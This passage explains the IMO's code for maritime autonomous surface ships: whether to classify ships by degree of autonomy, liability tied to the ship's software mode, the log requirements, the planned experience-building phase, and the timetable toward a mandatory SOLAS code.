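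Short labels are more useful early on, when regulators are looking for rules that obstruct autonomous ships. In 2017, IACS found that 191 of its own resolutions required a human presence on ships, and a 2018 pilot project considered what various levels of autonomy would mean for a few of them. Rough categories are good enough for this search because a mistake means that someone has to review a rule again, but it doesn't make a ship unsafe.

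Degrees also appeal to people who want a legal threshold. According to the IMO's report of the session that adopted the Code, one delegation raised the possibility of strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for ships with "higher levels of autonomy". The Code has no levels that such a rule could refer to, but legislators could instead make the owner strictly liable for a collision that happened while software was responsible for collision avoidance.

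This would target the risk better than a ship-wide degree, since a ship at a high degree may have been under manual control at the time. Investigators could check the facts because the Code calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including automated decisions. These logs should be available for at least 30 days, so evidence of the mode might be gone if an injured party asked for it later.

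A few categories would still be convenient for simple statistics or for a form used to sort thousands of ships. But an owner with a Record of MASS could attach the relevant page to such a form, and the reader would learn much more from the page than from a degree of autonomy.

### From a voluntary code to a binding one

The IMO wants to replace the voluntary Code with a mandatory one under SOLAS, its main safety treaty. Before that, owners and flag states will use the voluntary Code and report what they find during what the IMO calls an experience-building phase. The committee agreed to this phase in May 2026, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how the phase would work.

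The committee's next session is due in December 2026. It has agreed in principle to re-establish the working group at that session, and the group's draft instructions include designing the phase, a template for reports and a store for the data. The group would also draw up detailed requests for the IMO's specialist sub-committees, six of which are now involved in the work.

The proposals so far differ mainly in how much structure they would give the phase. South Korea suggested three stages, modelled on the IMO's experience with its rules on ballast water. Japan proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea wanted strict deadlines so that the phase would not delay the mandatory code. Some delegations worried about the burden on developing countries, where expertise in these systems is scarce.

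Under the Code, a flag state may treat a remote operations centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that the international watchkeeping standards can also apply to people ashore. This provision will need evidence. One delegation objected that there was too little experience to decide the matter, but the working group kept the provision. It offers a way around the rule that the bridge must never be unattended, at least for a ship with operators ashore. It doesn't obviously help a project such as B0|BZERO, whose officers may be elsewhere on the ship, because the Code defines a remote operations centre as a place away from the ship.

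The IMO's timetable is as follows:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Working group develops the framework for the experience-building phase |
| 2028 | IMO develops the mandatory code and considers a new SOLAS chapter |
| By 1 July 2030 | Expected adoption |
| 1 January 2032 | Entry into force |

These dates may well slip. When IMO committees agreed to develop the Code in 2021 and 2022, they planned to finish the voluntary version in 2025 and the mandatory one in 2028. In May 2026 several delegations called the new dates unrealistic and suggested that the Code enter into force in 2036. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, though it may revisit that target.

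Categories of some kind could return before then through the reporting template, because analysts comparing experience across ships will have to group the ships by function, by who supervises, by the number of ships per operator or by something else. The working group has to choose the template's data fields, and any data it leaves out in December may be hard to reconstruct when drafting of the mandatory code begins in 2028.
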